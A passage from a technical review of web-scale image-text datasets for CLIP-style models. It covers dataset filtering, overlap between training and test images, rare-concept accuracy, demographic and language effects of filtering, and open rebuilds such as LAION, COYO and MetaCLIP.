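| Training data | Direction | Slope | Changed-test accuracy when the standard test gives 84% |
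|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0° | cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.50 | 69% |
| Source B | 20° | cos 40° / cos 20° = 0.82 | 79% |
| Equal mixture | 10° | cos 50° / cos 10° = 0.65 | 74% |

The mixture has an intermediate slope because its average vector lies between those of the two sources. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for any proportions by showing that the slope either only increases or only decreases as the mixture shifts from one source to the other.

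Adding a less robust source can still raise accuracy on the changed test, even if it lowers the slope. The mixture would reach 79% on that test if the extra data raised it to 89% on the standard one. The same number of extra pairs from source B would usually help more.

The classifier in this model has a single direction, so it has to compromise between sources, but a neural network could in principle learn separate features for Flickr photos and for stock illustrations. The theorem is therefore a possible explanation for the dilution, and the evidence that real CLIP models behave this way comes from the experiments.

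### Filtering with a more robust model

The same mathematics gives a reason why LAION's filtering by CLIP score might work, which was unclear when LAION adopted it.

In the theorem, a filter model scores each example by how well it agrees with the filter model's direction, and the probability of keeping an example never falls as its score rises. If the filter model's slope is at most 1 and higher than that of a model trained on the raw data, then the average model trained on the kept examples has a slope above the raw-data model's and no higher than the filter's. In the worked example, filtering source A's data with a model that points at 20° would pull the trained model's direction from 0° towards 20° and raise its slope from 0.50 towards 0.82.

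The proof relies on the strong assumptions that there are two equally common classes, that the noise is Gaussian and equally large in every direction, and that training only averages the examples. With such noise, the filter changes the average only along its own direction, so the result moves only towards the filter model.

The proof also assumes that the filter model is more robust than a new model trained on the raw data would be. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody had shown this for OpenAI's CLIP and the raw Common Crawl pool. If the assumptions hold, a model trained on the filtered dataset can't be more robust than the filter model.

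### Copies of the test images

Web-trained models might also do well on changed images because those images were in their training data. ImageNet's pictures came from the web, and a crawl of hundreds of millions of images can easily include test images or near copies.

OpenAI left any copies of test images in CLIP's training data because removing them would have required knowing in advance every test that anyone might run. It measured the effect of this overlap on accuracy for 35 test datasets. For each dataset, it used a duplicate detector to search the training data for the test images, with a threshold that staff set by inspecting the matches. It then compared CLIP's accuracy on the full test with its accuracy on the images that had no match.

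The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%, and nine datasets had none. The largest overlap was 21.5%, on a test that asks which country a photo shows, because that test and part of CLIP's data both came from YFCC100M. The duplicate images raised accuracy on that test by only 0.2 points, perhaps because their captions often didn't mention the place. The largest gain on any dataset was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photos with 12.1% overlap.

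OpenAI couldn't check how many copies its detector missed among 400 million images. Comparing accuracy on copied and uncopied test images can also miss some of the effect of overlap, because training on a copied sketch of a dog may help a model recognise other sketches of dogs, which would raise accuracy on both groups.

Google removed near-copies of test images from ALIGN's data before training, so copied test images are unlikely to explain much of ALIGN's score. Jia and colleagues don't report a version trained with the copies left in, so how much removing them changed the score is unknown. The strict threshold for near-copies also kept most images that were only similar to test images. The filter would remove a resized copy of a test image but not another artist's drawing of the same breed of dog.

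### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed training images that were similar to test images, as well as copies of them, and retrained CLIP to measure the effect. They first reduced the training set, LAION-400M, to 200 million pairs by dropping duplicates and near-duplicates within it.

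Researchers found near-duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with 18 in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with a near-exact match.

Removing everything similar to a test set would also remove a great deal of ordinary data, so they used ImageNet as the yardstick:

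1. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, using the vectors of a CLIP image encoder.
2. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
3. They added ImageNet's own training photos to what remained, with captions such as "a photo of a dog".

After the deletions, each test image was as far from the closest remaining training image as from the closest image in ImageNet's training set. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP models trained on the data before and after the deletions.

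| LAION images deleted | Number deleted | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Deleting the training images closest to the test sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by about 5 points. An ordinary ImageNet model with 68% accuracy would be expected to get only about 14% on sketches, so the pruned CLIP model was still about 30 points ahead. Without the added ImageNet photos, accuracy on sketches fell from 48.6% to 42.0% in the strictest version. Copies and very close matches therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

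Pruning gave LAION and ImageNet the same distance between a test image and its closest training image, but it left LAION with many more images just beyond that distance. For ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned LAION data had 8.9 million images with more than 90% of the permitted similarity, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, for example, sketches of cats and horses could stay in the training data.

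Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tried the opposite selection and kept the 100 million images most similar to the six test sets. A model trained on these did as well on average as one trained on all 200 million, and 7 points better than one trained on a set of the same size from general deduplication. Choosing images similar to one ImageNet test set had no such benefit on handwritten digits or house numbers, where the effect was sometimes reversed. A dataset can therefore look efficient because someone chose its images for their similarity to the test sets.

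### Training on photographs only

To find out how much the remaining drawings mattered, the same research group sorted LAION's images into photographs and *renditions*, such as drawings, paintings and graphics, and removed the renditions (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*).

They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand. Images that kept fine surface texture counted as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and those in between as ambiguous. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and tuned them to 98% precision for both natural images and renditions. The classifiers selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, leaving out the 64% of images they couldn't place at that precision.

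At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's. In the pruned dataset from the 2023 study, at least 6.4% of the images, or about 12 million, were still renditions. Roughly three-quarters of the clear renditions had survived the pruning, so the study's model had trained on millions of drawings.

They then trained CLIP models on 57 million pairs each. The scores below are average accuracies on the test sets after the classifiers removed images of the wrong style.

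| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION pairs | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On most rendition tests, a model trained only on photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on the same number of random LAION pairs. The photograph-only model still did far better than guessing, so it could apply some of what it had learned from photographs to drawings. The ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training pairs, but ALIGN's dataset is about 30 times larger than the largest one tested.

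The test sets also contained images of the wrong type. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images checked by hand, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. The model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests, about 4 points higher than on the cleaned ones, so earlier studies probably overstated how well models handle unfamiliar styles.

The team didn't match the objects shown in the experiment's photographs and renditions, so adding renditions may also have added objects that the photographs lacked. However, replacing 13 million photographs changed accuracy on photographs by less than a point, which suggests that object coverage was not the main difference. The ambiguous images may also matter, but nobody has tested them separately yet.

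This result shows that the advice against mixing doesn't always hold. Flickr and LAION each already contained varied pictures, and combining them gave intermediate results. Adding renditions to photographs supplied a missing kind of image and more than doubled accuracy on renditions, with almost no drawback. According to the paper's text, the best overall balance was one rendition for every one to three photographs, but a figure caption reverses the ratio.

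### Learning a style from other objects

The 2023 and 2024 results are consistent if a model can learn to recognize objects in sketches by training on sketches of other objects. The 2025 experiments by Kempf and colleagues suggest that it can. When they added only sketches of unrelated objects to the ordinary pictures, accuracy on the test sketches rose to 27.1%, nearly as high as with four other styles.

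CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches after the 2023 pruning. This may be because the pruning removed the closest matches to the test images but left sketches of many other objects.

Some added styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly lowered accuracy on the test style. The number of sketches of the tested objects that a model needed to match one trained on such sketches grew roughly in proportion to the gap between them. Kempf and colleagues found the same patterns with other image encoders, with SigLIP's sigmoid loss and with larger sets of ordinary pictures.

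### What "out of distribution" can mean

Images are *out of distribution* for a model if they differ systematically from its training data. Anyone can check this for a model trained on ImageNet, because the training set is available and consists almost entirely of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for a model trained on general web data, so they define robustness by the difference between two test sets, which requires no access to the training data. In this usage, "out of distribution" means only that the images are unlike ImageNet's, and they may still be common in the model's own training data.

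Studies of overlap use two stricter criteria for separating training and test data. One requires that the training data contain no copies or near-duplicates of the test images, and the other that it contain nothing in their style. Researchers could apply both to LAION because its data is public. The training data for CLIP and ALIGN is not, so outsiders have to rely on what the laboratories report.

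OpenAI searched CLIP's training data for images resembling the handwritten digits of MNIST and found almost none. CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, below a simple classifier that uses only the raw pixels. OpenAI concluded that CLIP does little to fix deep learning's underlying weakness on unfamiliar data, and instead relies on training data so varied that almost everything will be familiar.

Google has published no such search for ALIGN. If ALIGN's 1.8 billion pairs contained renditions at LAION's minimum rate of 7.9%, they would include about 140 million renditions. The true share could be quite different, because LAION's pairs were selected with a CLIP model and ALIGN's with simple rules.

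Outsiders who can't see the training data can still rule out copies by testing on photographs taken after the data was collected. OpenAI says ObjectNet can't overlap with CLIP's data because ObjectNet's photographs were taken later. This method works only if the laboratory discloses when it collected the data, and new photographs may still resemble those in the training data. ALIGN's 92.2% on ImageNet-R is therefore good evidence that ALIGN recognises objects in art, but outsiders can't tell from it how ALIGN would handle a style that its training data lacked.

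## Rare concepts and under-represented people

A web dataset with many photographs and drawings can still have almost no pictures of a particular bird, aircraft or tool, because web text mentions a few things very often and most things rarely. In Meta's reconstruction of CLIP's data, a small share of the queries supplied nearly all the matches, and many queries found none. The rare things include many objects and places outside rich, English-speaking countries, and some data-cleaning methods make them rarer.

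### Counting concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how far a model's accuracy on a thing depends on how often that thing appears in the training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, using class names such as "tench" and nouns from captions and prompts. They then counted each concept in three steps:

1. Software reduced the nouns in every caption to their dictionary forms and listed the captions that contained the concept. If a name had several words, all of them had to appear.
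2. An image-tagging model marked which of the concepts were visible in each picture.
3. A pair counted only if both its caption and its picture matched.

"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" counted how often concepts appeared in five training sets, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, and compared the counts with the scores of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Concepts that were common or rare in one dataset tended to be so in the others, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, even though different teams had collected the datasets in different ways.

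Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, for two CLIP models with the same ViT-B/16 image encoder.

| Matching pairs in the training data | Trained on Conceptual 12M | Trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 51.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 25.6 | 52.1 | 
| 10 to 100 | 32.1 | 57.1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 45.7 | 61.3 |
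| 1,000 to 10,000 | 57.1 | 70.7 |

A straight line through the four LAION-400M averages above zero, with each placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, is roughly

accuracy ≈ 48 + 6 · log₁₀(f),

where f is the number of matching pairs. A concept with 100 pairs would get about 60%. Raising that to 66% would take 900 more pairs, the next 6 points would take another 9,000, and the 6 after that another 90,000. This is what the "exponential data" of the title refers to.

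Udandarao and colleagues tested the trend in two ways. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a 200-million-pair version of LAION, and they examined models trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs. Accuracy was lower after the removal, but in both cases it still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency.

### What the counts can't settle

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's zero-shot scores don't show an ability to handle new concepts, because the test concepts were already in the training data. But in the top row of the table, the LAION-400M model scored 51.8% on concepts with no matching pairs, higher than the Conceptual 12M model scored on concepts with hundreds. Either the software missed many examples or the model learned about these concepts from related ones. Missed examples are likely, because the counting rule is strict and Udandarao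 and colleagues set the image tagger to avoid false matches even if it overlooked true ones.

Rare concepts may also be harder to classify for reasons other than rarity. Many are bird species or aircraft models, which a classifier has to tell apart from near-identical alternatives. None of these experiments added pictures of a rare concept and retrained the model, so they don't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of difficulty.

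Frequency also seems to matter less as datasets grow. The same kind of line for Conceptual 12M rises by about 11 points for every tenfold increase in frequency, compared with 6 for LAION-400M. Wen and colleagues similarly found that, in ImageNet, accuracy was less closely related to class frequency for CLIP models than for ordinary classifiers, and that the relationship weakened further with more training data.

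Udandarao and colleagues built *Let It Wag!* to test rare concepts directly. Its 290 categories, on which HQ-CLIP's generated captions did poorly, include eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They collected 130,000 pictures dated after January 2023, to limit overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder scored 45.3%, against 75.5% on ImageNet. This 30-point drop is one of many in the paper's full results that exceed the 20-point maximum given in its text. Better data and larger models narrow the gap. A ViT-H/14 trained on data selected by Apple's filter scored 71.9%, against 83.4% on ImageNet.

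### Showing the model more rare things

Liang and colleagues' cluster sampling takes fewer images from large clusters and repeats images from small ones. It improved accuracy on rare concepts even more than on ImageNet. On LAION-400M, it reached 42.1% on the rare-concept benchmark *Let It Wag!*, compared with 31.9% for random sampling with the same number of samples. The method added no new images of rare concepts, so their small share of training is part of the problem, along with the small number of examples.

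The method raised accuracy on some subjects but lowered it on some common ones. In an experiment on filtered DataComp pairs, accuracy on 200 bird species rose from 50.7% to 65.2%, while accuracy on car models fell from 83.7% to 74.7%. Car pictures are probably plentiful on the web, so the method would have trained the model on fewer of them.

Another way to cover rare concepts is to search for images of them. Ging and colleagues built a dataset from image searches for entities in Wikidata and WordNet. Their model, trained on 33 million images, scored 26.1% on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of 10,000 species. A model with the same encoder trained on DataComp-1B, which has over 40 times as many images, scored 12.6%.

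They also tested 400 species whose names they had excluded from their searches. The model identified 42.7% of the pictures correctly, while a version trained on data without any living things scored 6.9%. The full model could apparently infer much about an unfamiliar species from its relatives, helped by class names that could include the species' scientific classification. Some pictures of the excluded species may still have turned up in other searches, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a model recognises only what it has often seen.

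Targeted data can also be used to fine-tune an existing model, with some loss on other benchmarks. When Ging and colleagues fine-tuned the DataComp-1B model on their images, accuracy on iNaturalist rose to 29.5% and ImageNet accuracy barely changed. Retrieval scores fell from 54.0% to 50.8%, and accuracy on changed versions of ImageNet fell from 56.3% to 53.3%.

### Whose pictures pass the filter

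CLIP-score filtering can make an uneven dataset more uneven. A CLIP model that has learned little about a subject may give a low score to an accurate caption about it, so the filter discards the pair. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, looked for this effect in DataComp's smallest pool. They scored its 12.8 million pairs with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and kept the top 30%, a threshold of 0.243. For each group of pairs, they calculated the *pass rate*, the share the filter kept.

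Pass rates differed greatly by language. In a random sample of 100,000 texts, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. If the sample passed at the usual 30%, only about 20% of the other texts did, and English made up about 57% of the texts that passed. Among other languages, Western European ones such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates. Websites with country domains outside the West also tended to lose more of their pairs. The gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller among English texts, and sometimes absent, so language explains much of the gap.

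For people, Hong and colleagues used both words and faces. Texts containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than texts with other identity words. To study faces, they ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and kept the 11,000 or so with exactly one detected face:

- The software labelled 42% more of these images male than female. After filtering, the difference was 64%, because images labelled male had a pass rate 3.8 points higher.
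- Among people the software judged to be under 20, images labelled female passed more often. Above that age the pattern reversed, and older women had especially low pass rates.
- In a separate grouping by race, images grouped as Asian had the lowest pass rate, followed by White, Latino and Black.

Hong and colleagues call the general pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of what was already scarce. Their results for gender and language fit this pattern, but their results for race do not. White faces made up two-thirds of the images and had the second-lowest pass rate, while the much smaller Black group had the highest.

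The filter also favoured certain kinds of website. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 points above the next category. Shops and some American and British news sites also did well, while news and media sites as a whole fell below average. Stock-photo sites caption their pictures to sell them, which may be why their captions match the images so well.

Software guessed these group labels, and Hong and colleagues list several problems with them. Face-analysis tools make more errors for some groups than others and recognise only two genders. An identity word in a caption may not describe anyone in the picture, and "black" and "white" mostly referred to clothes, so Hong and colleagues excluded those two words. The grouping by race used CLIP's image vectors, so the model family under examination also helped define the groups. A group's pass rate may also be low because the websites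 where its pictures appear write poor alt text. The audit covers only the filtering step, so it shows a change in the data but not how much worse a model trained on that data would treat anyone.

### English-only training data

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models to find out what models lose when their training data is filtered by language. They used Google's WebLI collection of web pairs in three forms: the English pairs alone, pairs in all languages, and pairs in all languages with the text translated into English. They trained three SigLIP models on each form, from different random starting points, and each model processed 10 billion pairs. The table gives average scores in per cent; the MS-COCO scores are R@1.

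| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| MS-COCO, image to text | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
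| MS-COCO, text to image | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

Training on worldwide data with translation raised scores on all four international tests and lowered them on the three standard ones. The English-only models tended to mistake landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. For example, one labelled Tehran's Milad Tower as Toronto's CN Tower. A laboratory that judged its data by ImageNet and MS-COCO would choose the English filter and miss these errors.

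Except on landmarks, the gains were only 1 to 2 points. Without translation they were smaller still, and on household objects the difference was within the margin of error. Since the tests used English class names, translation may help by connecting foreign pictures to those names.

The effect on poorer households is larger than the averages suggest. Dollar Street records the monthly income of the home where each picture was taken. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated worldwide data reduced the gap only to 27.4 points, so the language filter is just one of its causes.

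Pouget and colleagues avoided most of the trade-off by training on worldwide data first and then briefly fine-tuning on English pairs. The resulting models matched or beat the English-only ones on ImageNet and MS-COCO and still did better on the international tests. Models trained first on English data stayed behind on the international tests even after fine-tuning on worldwide data.

*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports that training on translated captions beat training on the original web captions, but that the gain depended on filtering the whole pool by CLIP score again after translation. A filter trained on English text would probably have discarded many good non-English pairs before translation.

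### Larger models and misleading cues

More data and better filters might reduce bias, but much of the progress since CLIP has come from larger models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 24 datasets. They measured how easily misleading cues fooled each model, using two tests besides ImageNet:

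- **CelebA** asks whether a celebrity has blond hair. The misleading cue is gender, because blond men are rare in the pictures.
- **UrbanCars** asks whether a car is a city type or a country type. The pictures are composites with two cues, the background and a nearby object, so a pickup truck may stand on a city street beside a traffic light.

The score on both is *worst-group accuracy*. For CelebA, this is the lowest of the accuracies for four groups: blond men, blond women, other men and other women. A model that does well on average by relying on the cue will score badly.

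Sarridis and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between model size and score, where 1 means that larger models always score higher and 0 means no relationship.

| | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ImageNet but no better at resisting two cues at once. Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in the size of the vision transformer. The larger model won 25 times on ImageNet, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it scored 4.2 points lower on average, but it won 12 times and lost 13. These scores varied too much to show that size does harm, but they suggest that a larger model offers no reliable protection. For example, four successively larger models trained on LAION-2B scored 72.8%,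 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%.

The link with dataset size is encouraging, but the smallest datasets produced models that were bad at everything, which would create some correlation by itself. Sarridis and colleagues also report that models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, a set of similar size that they call unfiltered, averaged 54.1%.

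That comparison has two weaknesses. First, DFNDR-2B adds extra training signals to filtered pairs, and the plain filtered set, DFN-2B, averaged only 62.8%. Second, the "unfiltered" set may have been curated. A ViT-L/14 trained on it reached 77.9% on ImageNet, well above the 72.3% the same design reached when trained on DataComp's raw pool, and close to the 79.2% that Udandarao and colleagues list for Meta's balanced selection from Common Crawl. If it is Meta's selection, the 25-point gap is between two kinds of curation.

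The results offer a rough test of Meta CLIP 2, which extends Meta's balancing method to worldwide data. With the largest encoder at the same image size, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 78.9% with the earlier data to 86.1% with Meta CLIP 2. UrbanCars fell from 55.6% to 52.0%, and ImageNet from 80.9% to 79.9%. With the next-largest encoder, CelebA and UrbanCars improved, but ImageNet fell by 6 points. CelebA improved with both encoders, though the new selection process changed more than geographic coverage. None of these three tests includes the landmarks and household objects on which worldwide data helped Google's models.

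## Rebuilding datasets that were never released

Most of the counts in the last few sections, from near-copies of test images to drawings and rare birds, come from LAION's datasets and other public collections. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can make the same counts for CLIP's 400 million pairs or ALIGN's 1.8 billion, because neither company released its data:

| | CLIP | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Released | Not released |
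| Training code | Not released | Not released |
| Training pairs | Not released | Not released |

Five years later, the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes CLIP's dataset as unreleased.

CLIP's weights are public, so anyone can test the model or build on it, but without the training pairs outsiders can't check how many test images it trained on. OpenAI searched for copies itself and couldn't say how many its detector missed. When the data is public, a second team can check the first team's result. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) compared compact image fingerprints and found little or no overlap between LAION and their test sets. A later search of LAION found near-duplicates of about 3% of ImageNet-Sketch.

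Outsiders can't repeat or extend the experiments either. Jia and colleagues shrank ALIGN's data only by random sampling, and nobody else can try a CLIP-score filter on it.

Errors are also hard to trace when the training data is unreleased. CLIP gave a high score to the caption "Steam user avatar image", plausibly because it had trained on many pairs with similar captions, but only OpenAI can check. With LAION, a researcher can search for the phrase and see which images it was paired with.

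### LAION-400M and LAION-5B

LAION published the first rebuild in 2021. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe how they made it from Common Crawl:

1. Find every image with alt text in the crawl's records, and download the images.
2. Drop a pair if the text has fewer than 5 characters or the image file is smaller than 5 kilobytes, and drop repeats of the same link and text.
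3. Score the remaining pairs with OpenAI's CLIP and drop those below 0.3, a threshold the team chose by looking at examples.

LAION released the links and texts for the remaining 413 million pairs, but not the pictures. It also released the CLIP vectors, a search index and img2dataset, a program that downloads images from a list of links. One ordinary server could download 100 million images in 20 hours, so the whole set would take about three and a half days.

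*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) started from about 50 billion images, and the CLIP-score filter removed some 90% of them. Of the 5.85 billion pairs that remained, 2.32 billion have English text and form the subset called LAION-2B. Another 2.26 billion have text in more than 100 other languages, most commonly Russian. The last 1.27 billion have text in no clear language, and many of these captions are names of products and places.

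The team filtered with ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model, because OpenAI hadn't yet released the larger ones. They expected a larger model to select cleaner pairs, but later filtering experiments found that models that are better at classification don't always filter better.

### COYO-700M and a second ALIGN

The closest rebuild of ALIGN's data came from the Korean company Kakao Brain. According to the *Dataset Card for COYO-700M*, the company collected about 10 billion pairs of images and alt text that Common Crawl had gathered between October 2020 and August 2021. It copied ALIGN's limits on image size, aspect ratio, minimum text length and repeated texts almost exactly. It also required a noun in every text and allowed up to 256 words, where ALIGN allowed 20. Kakao Brain published a CLIP score for each pair but didn't filter by it.

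These rules kept 747 million pairs, or 7.5% of the candidates. If ALIGN's undisclosed rejection rate was similar, its 1.8 billion pairs came from a raw collection of roughly 24 billion.

Kakao Brain then wrote its own version of ALIGN and trained it on COYO-700M. *COYO-ALIGN* compares this model's scores with those of Google's model, which uses the same encoders, EfficientNet-B7 and BERT-Base. It also compares smaller models that each company trained on Conceptual Captions. The retrieval columns give R@1 on MS-COCO.

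| Model | Training data | ImageNet neighbours | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, B7 | 1.8 billion ALIGN pairs | 69.3 | 55.4 | 41.7 |
| Kakao Brain, B7 | COYO-700M | 68.6 | 61.2 | 43.1 |
| Google, B3 | Conceptual Captions | 48.9 | 22.1 | 17.3 |
| Kakao Brain, B3 | Conceptual Captions | 46.2 | 21.2 | 17.0 |

Kakao Brain's larger model, trained on about 40% as many pairs as Google's, was within a point of it on ImageNet nearest-neighbour classification and ahead in retrieval. This is good evidence that ALIGN's recipe works on a public crawl and didn't depend on anything special in Google's crawl. It also fits Google's finding that a random tenth of the ALIGN data gave nearly the same scores.

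The lead of almost 6 points in image-to-text search is harder to explain. COYO's longer captions may have helped. Copies of the MS-COCO test photos may also have remained in COYO, since Kakao Brain searched for them by comparing image fingerprints, while Google used a more elaborate search with a trained model. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

The smaller models can be used to check the code, because Kakao Brain and Google both trained them on Conceptual Captions. Kakao Brain's scores were slightly lower, but only 86% of the dataset's images were still available for download in September 2022. The team also found that results depended on how many chips shared each batch, an effect it had to imitate in software to match Google's setup.

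Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists Kakao Brain's model as *ALIGN (base model)*, so a researcher who downloads "ALIGN" there is testing Google's design trained on Kakao Brain's data.

### OpenCLIP and the equal-compute gap

The LAION team used OpenCLIP, an open-source program for training CLIP-style models, to train copies of OpenAI's models on LAION-400M. Schuhmann and colleagues conclude that these copies match or come close to the originals. That is fair for the smallest image encoder, where the copy was only 0.4 points behind on ImageNet, but the gap grew to 1.3 points with ViT-B/16 and 2.8 with ViT-L/14.

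Gadre and colleagues list the scores for ViT-L/14 at equal compute, and Cherti and colleagues supply the longer run in the last row:

| Training data | Pairs | Samples seen | ImageNet, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's private dataset | 400 million | 13 billion | 75.5 |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 13 billion | 72.8 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 13 billion | 73.1 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 75.2 |

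The first three models had the same network and the same amount of training, so the differences in their scores come mostly from the data. The model trained on OpenAI's pairs scored 2.7 points higher than the one trained on an equal number of LAION pairs. Using nearly six times as many LAION pairs closed only 0.3 points of that gap, and the LAION model needed about 2.6 times as much training to come close to OpenAI's. Public data first beat CLIP's at equal compute in 2023, when a model trained on DataComp-1B reached 79.2%.

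The gap also depended on the test. On ObjectNet's photographs of household objects, the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M was 9.1 points behind OpenAI's, but the two tied on sketches. With smaller encoders, the LAION models were 4 to 7 points ahead on sketches, so LAION's data was not uniformly worse than OpenAI's.

### Scaling laws that change with the data

Cherti and colleagues studied this difference by training OpenCLIP models of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs, for 3, 13 or 34 billion samples. They skipped some of the most expensive combinations. They then fitted a power law,

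E = β · C^α,

to the best model at each level of compute. E is the error, C is the total compute used in training, and β and α are constants. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the law is a straight line with slope α, and a more negative α means that extra compute removes errors faster. Ten times more compute multiplies the error by 10^α.

They fitted the same law to three of OpenAI's models. The last two columns show the share of errors that ten times more compute would remove, calculated from the slopes. The retrieval figures use recall at 5.

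| Test | Slope, LAION | Slope, CLIP's data | Errors removed, LAION | Errors removed, CLIP's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 | −0.16 | 22% | 31% |
| Changed versions of ImageNet | −0.13 | −0.24 | 26% | 42% |
| MS-COCO retrieval | −0.08 | −0.05 | 17% | 11% |
| Flickr30K retrieval | −0.19 | −0.10 | 35% | 21% |

Models trained on OpenAI's data improved faster with scale at classification, while models trained on LAION improved faster at retrieval. The best LAION-trained ViT-L/14 nearly matched OpenAI's on ImageNet but scored 71.1% against 61.1% on MS-COCO retrieval. A laboratory that used only ImageNet to measure how well its data scales could therefore choose the wrong dataset for a search engine.

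Cherti and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's query list, which includes the WordNet terms behind ImageNet's classes, suited its data to ImageNet. They also suggest that LAION's filter suited its data to retrieval, which tests image-text matching, because it kept pairs whose image and text agreed closely. They did not test either explanation.

The slopes for OpenAI's data come from only three models. All three trained on the same 400 million pairs for about the same number of samples, so their compute varied only with network size, while the LAION models varied in dataset size, number of samples and network size. The team couldn't train more models on OpenAI's data because it is private. They did rule out some other causes. Changing the batch size from 32,000 to about 88,000 moved results by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and training on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B gave about the same results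 as training on LAION-400M.

More data helped only when the rest of the training was scaled up to match. The two smallest encoders gained nothing from an increase from 400 million to 2 billion pairs until they also trained for 34 billion samples. A ViT-L/14 gained almost nothing from longer training on 400 million pairs and needed more data to benefit.

The LAION law predicted 79.1% on ImageNet for an even larger encoder, ViT-g/14, trained on LAION-2B for 34 billion samples. This was fairly close to the 78.5% that Gadre and colleagues list for a model with the same design, data and number of samples.

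### MetaCLIP

Xu and colleagues at Meta rebuilt CLIP's selection procedure instead of filtering with CLIP itself. Their method, MetaCLIP, matches texts to their reconstruction of OpenAI's 500,000-entry query list and limits how many pairs the common entries contribute. One pass through the texts counts the matches for each entry, and a second samples pairs at random to apply the limit. The second pass needs only the counts, so it can handle each pair separately without building a list of texts for every entry. The procedure doesn't use the images, so Meta could choose pairs first and download only the images for those pairs.

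To measure each step, Xu and colleagues trained the same small model, ViT-B/32, for 12.8 billion samples on each dataset:

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl | 1.1 billion | 54.1 |
| English text only | 400 million | 57.4 |
| English text that matches the list | 400 million | 60.8 |
| The same, with the cap | 400 million | 65.5 |
| CLIP's private dataset | 400 million | 63.4 |
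| LAION-400M | 407 million | 60.0 |

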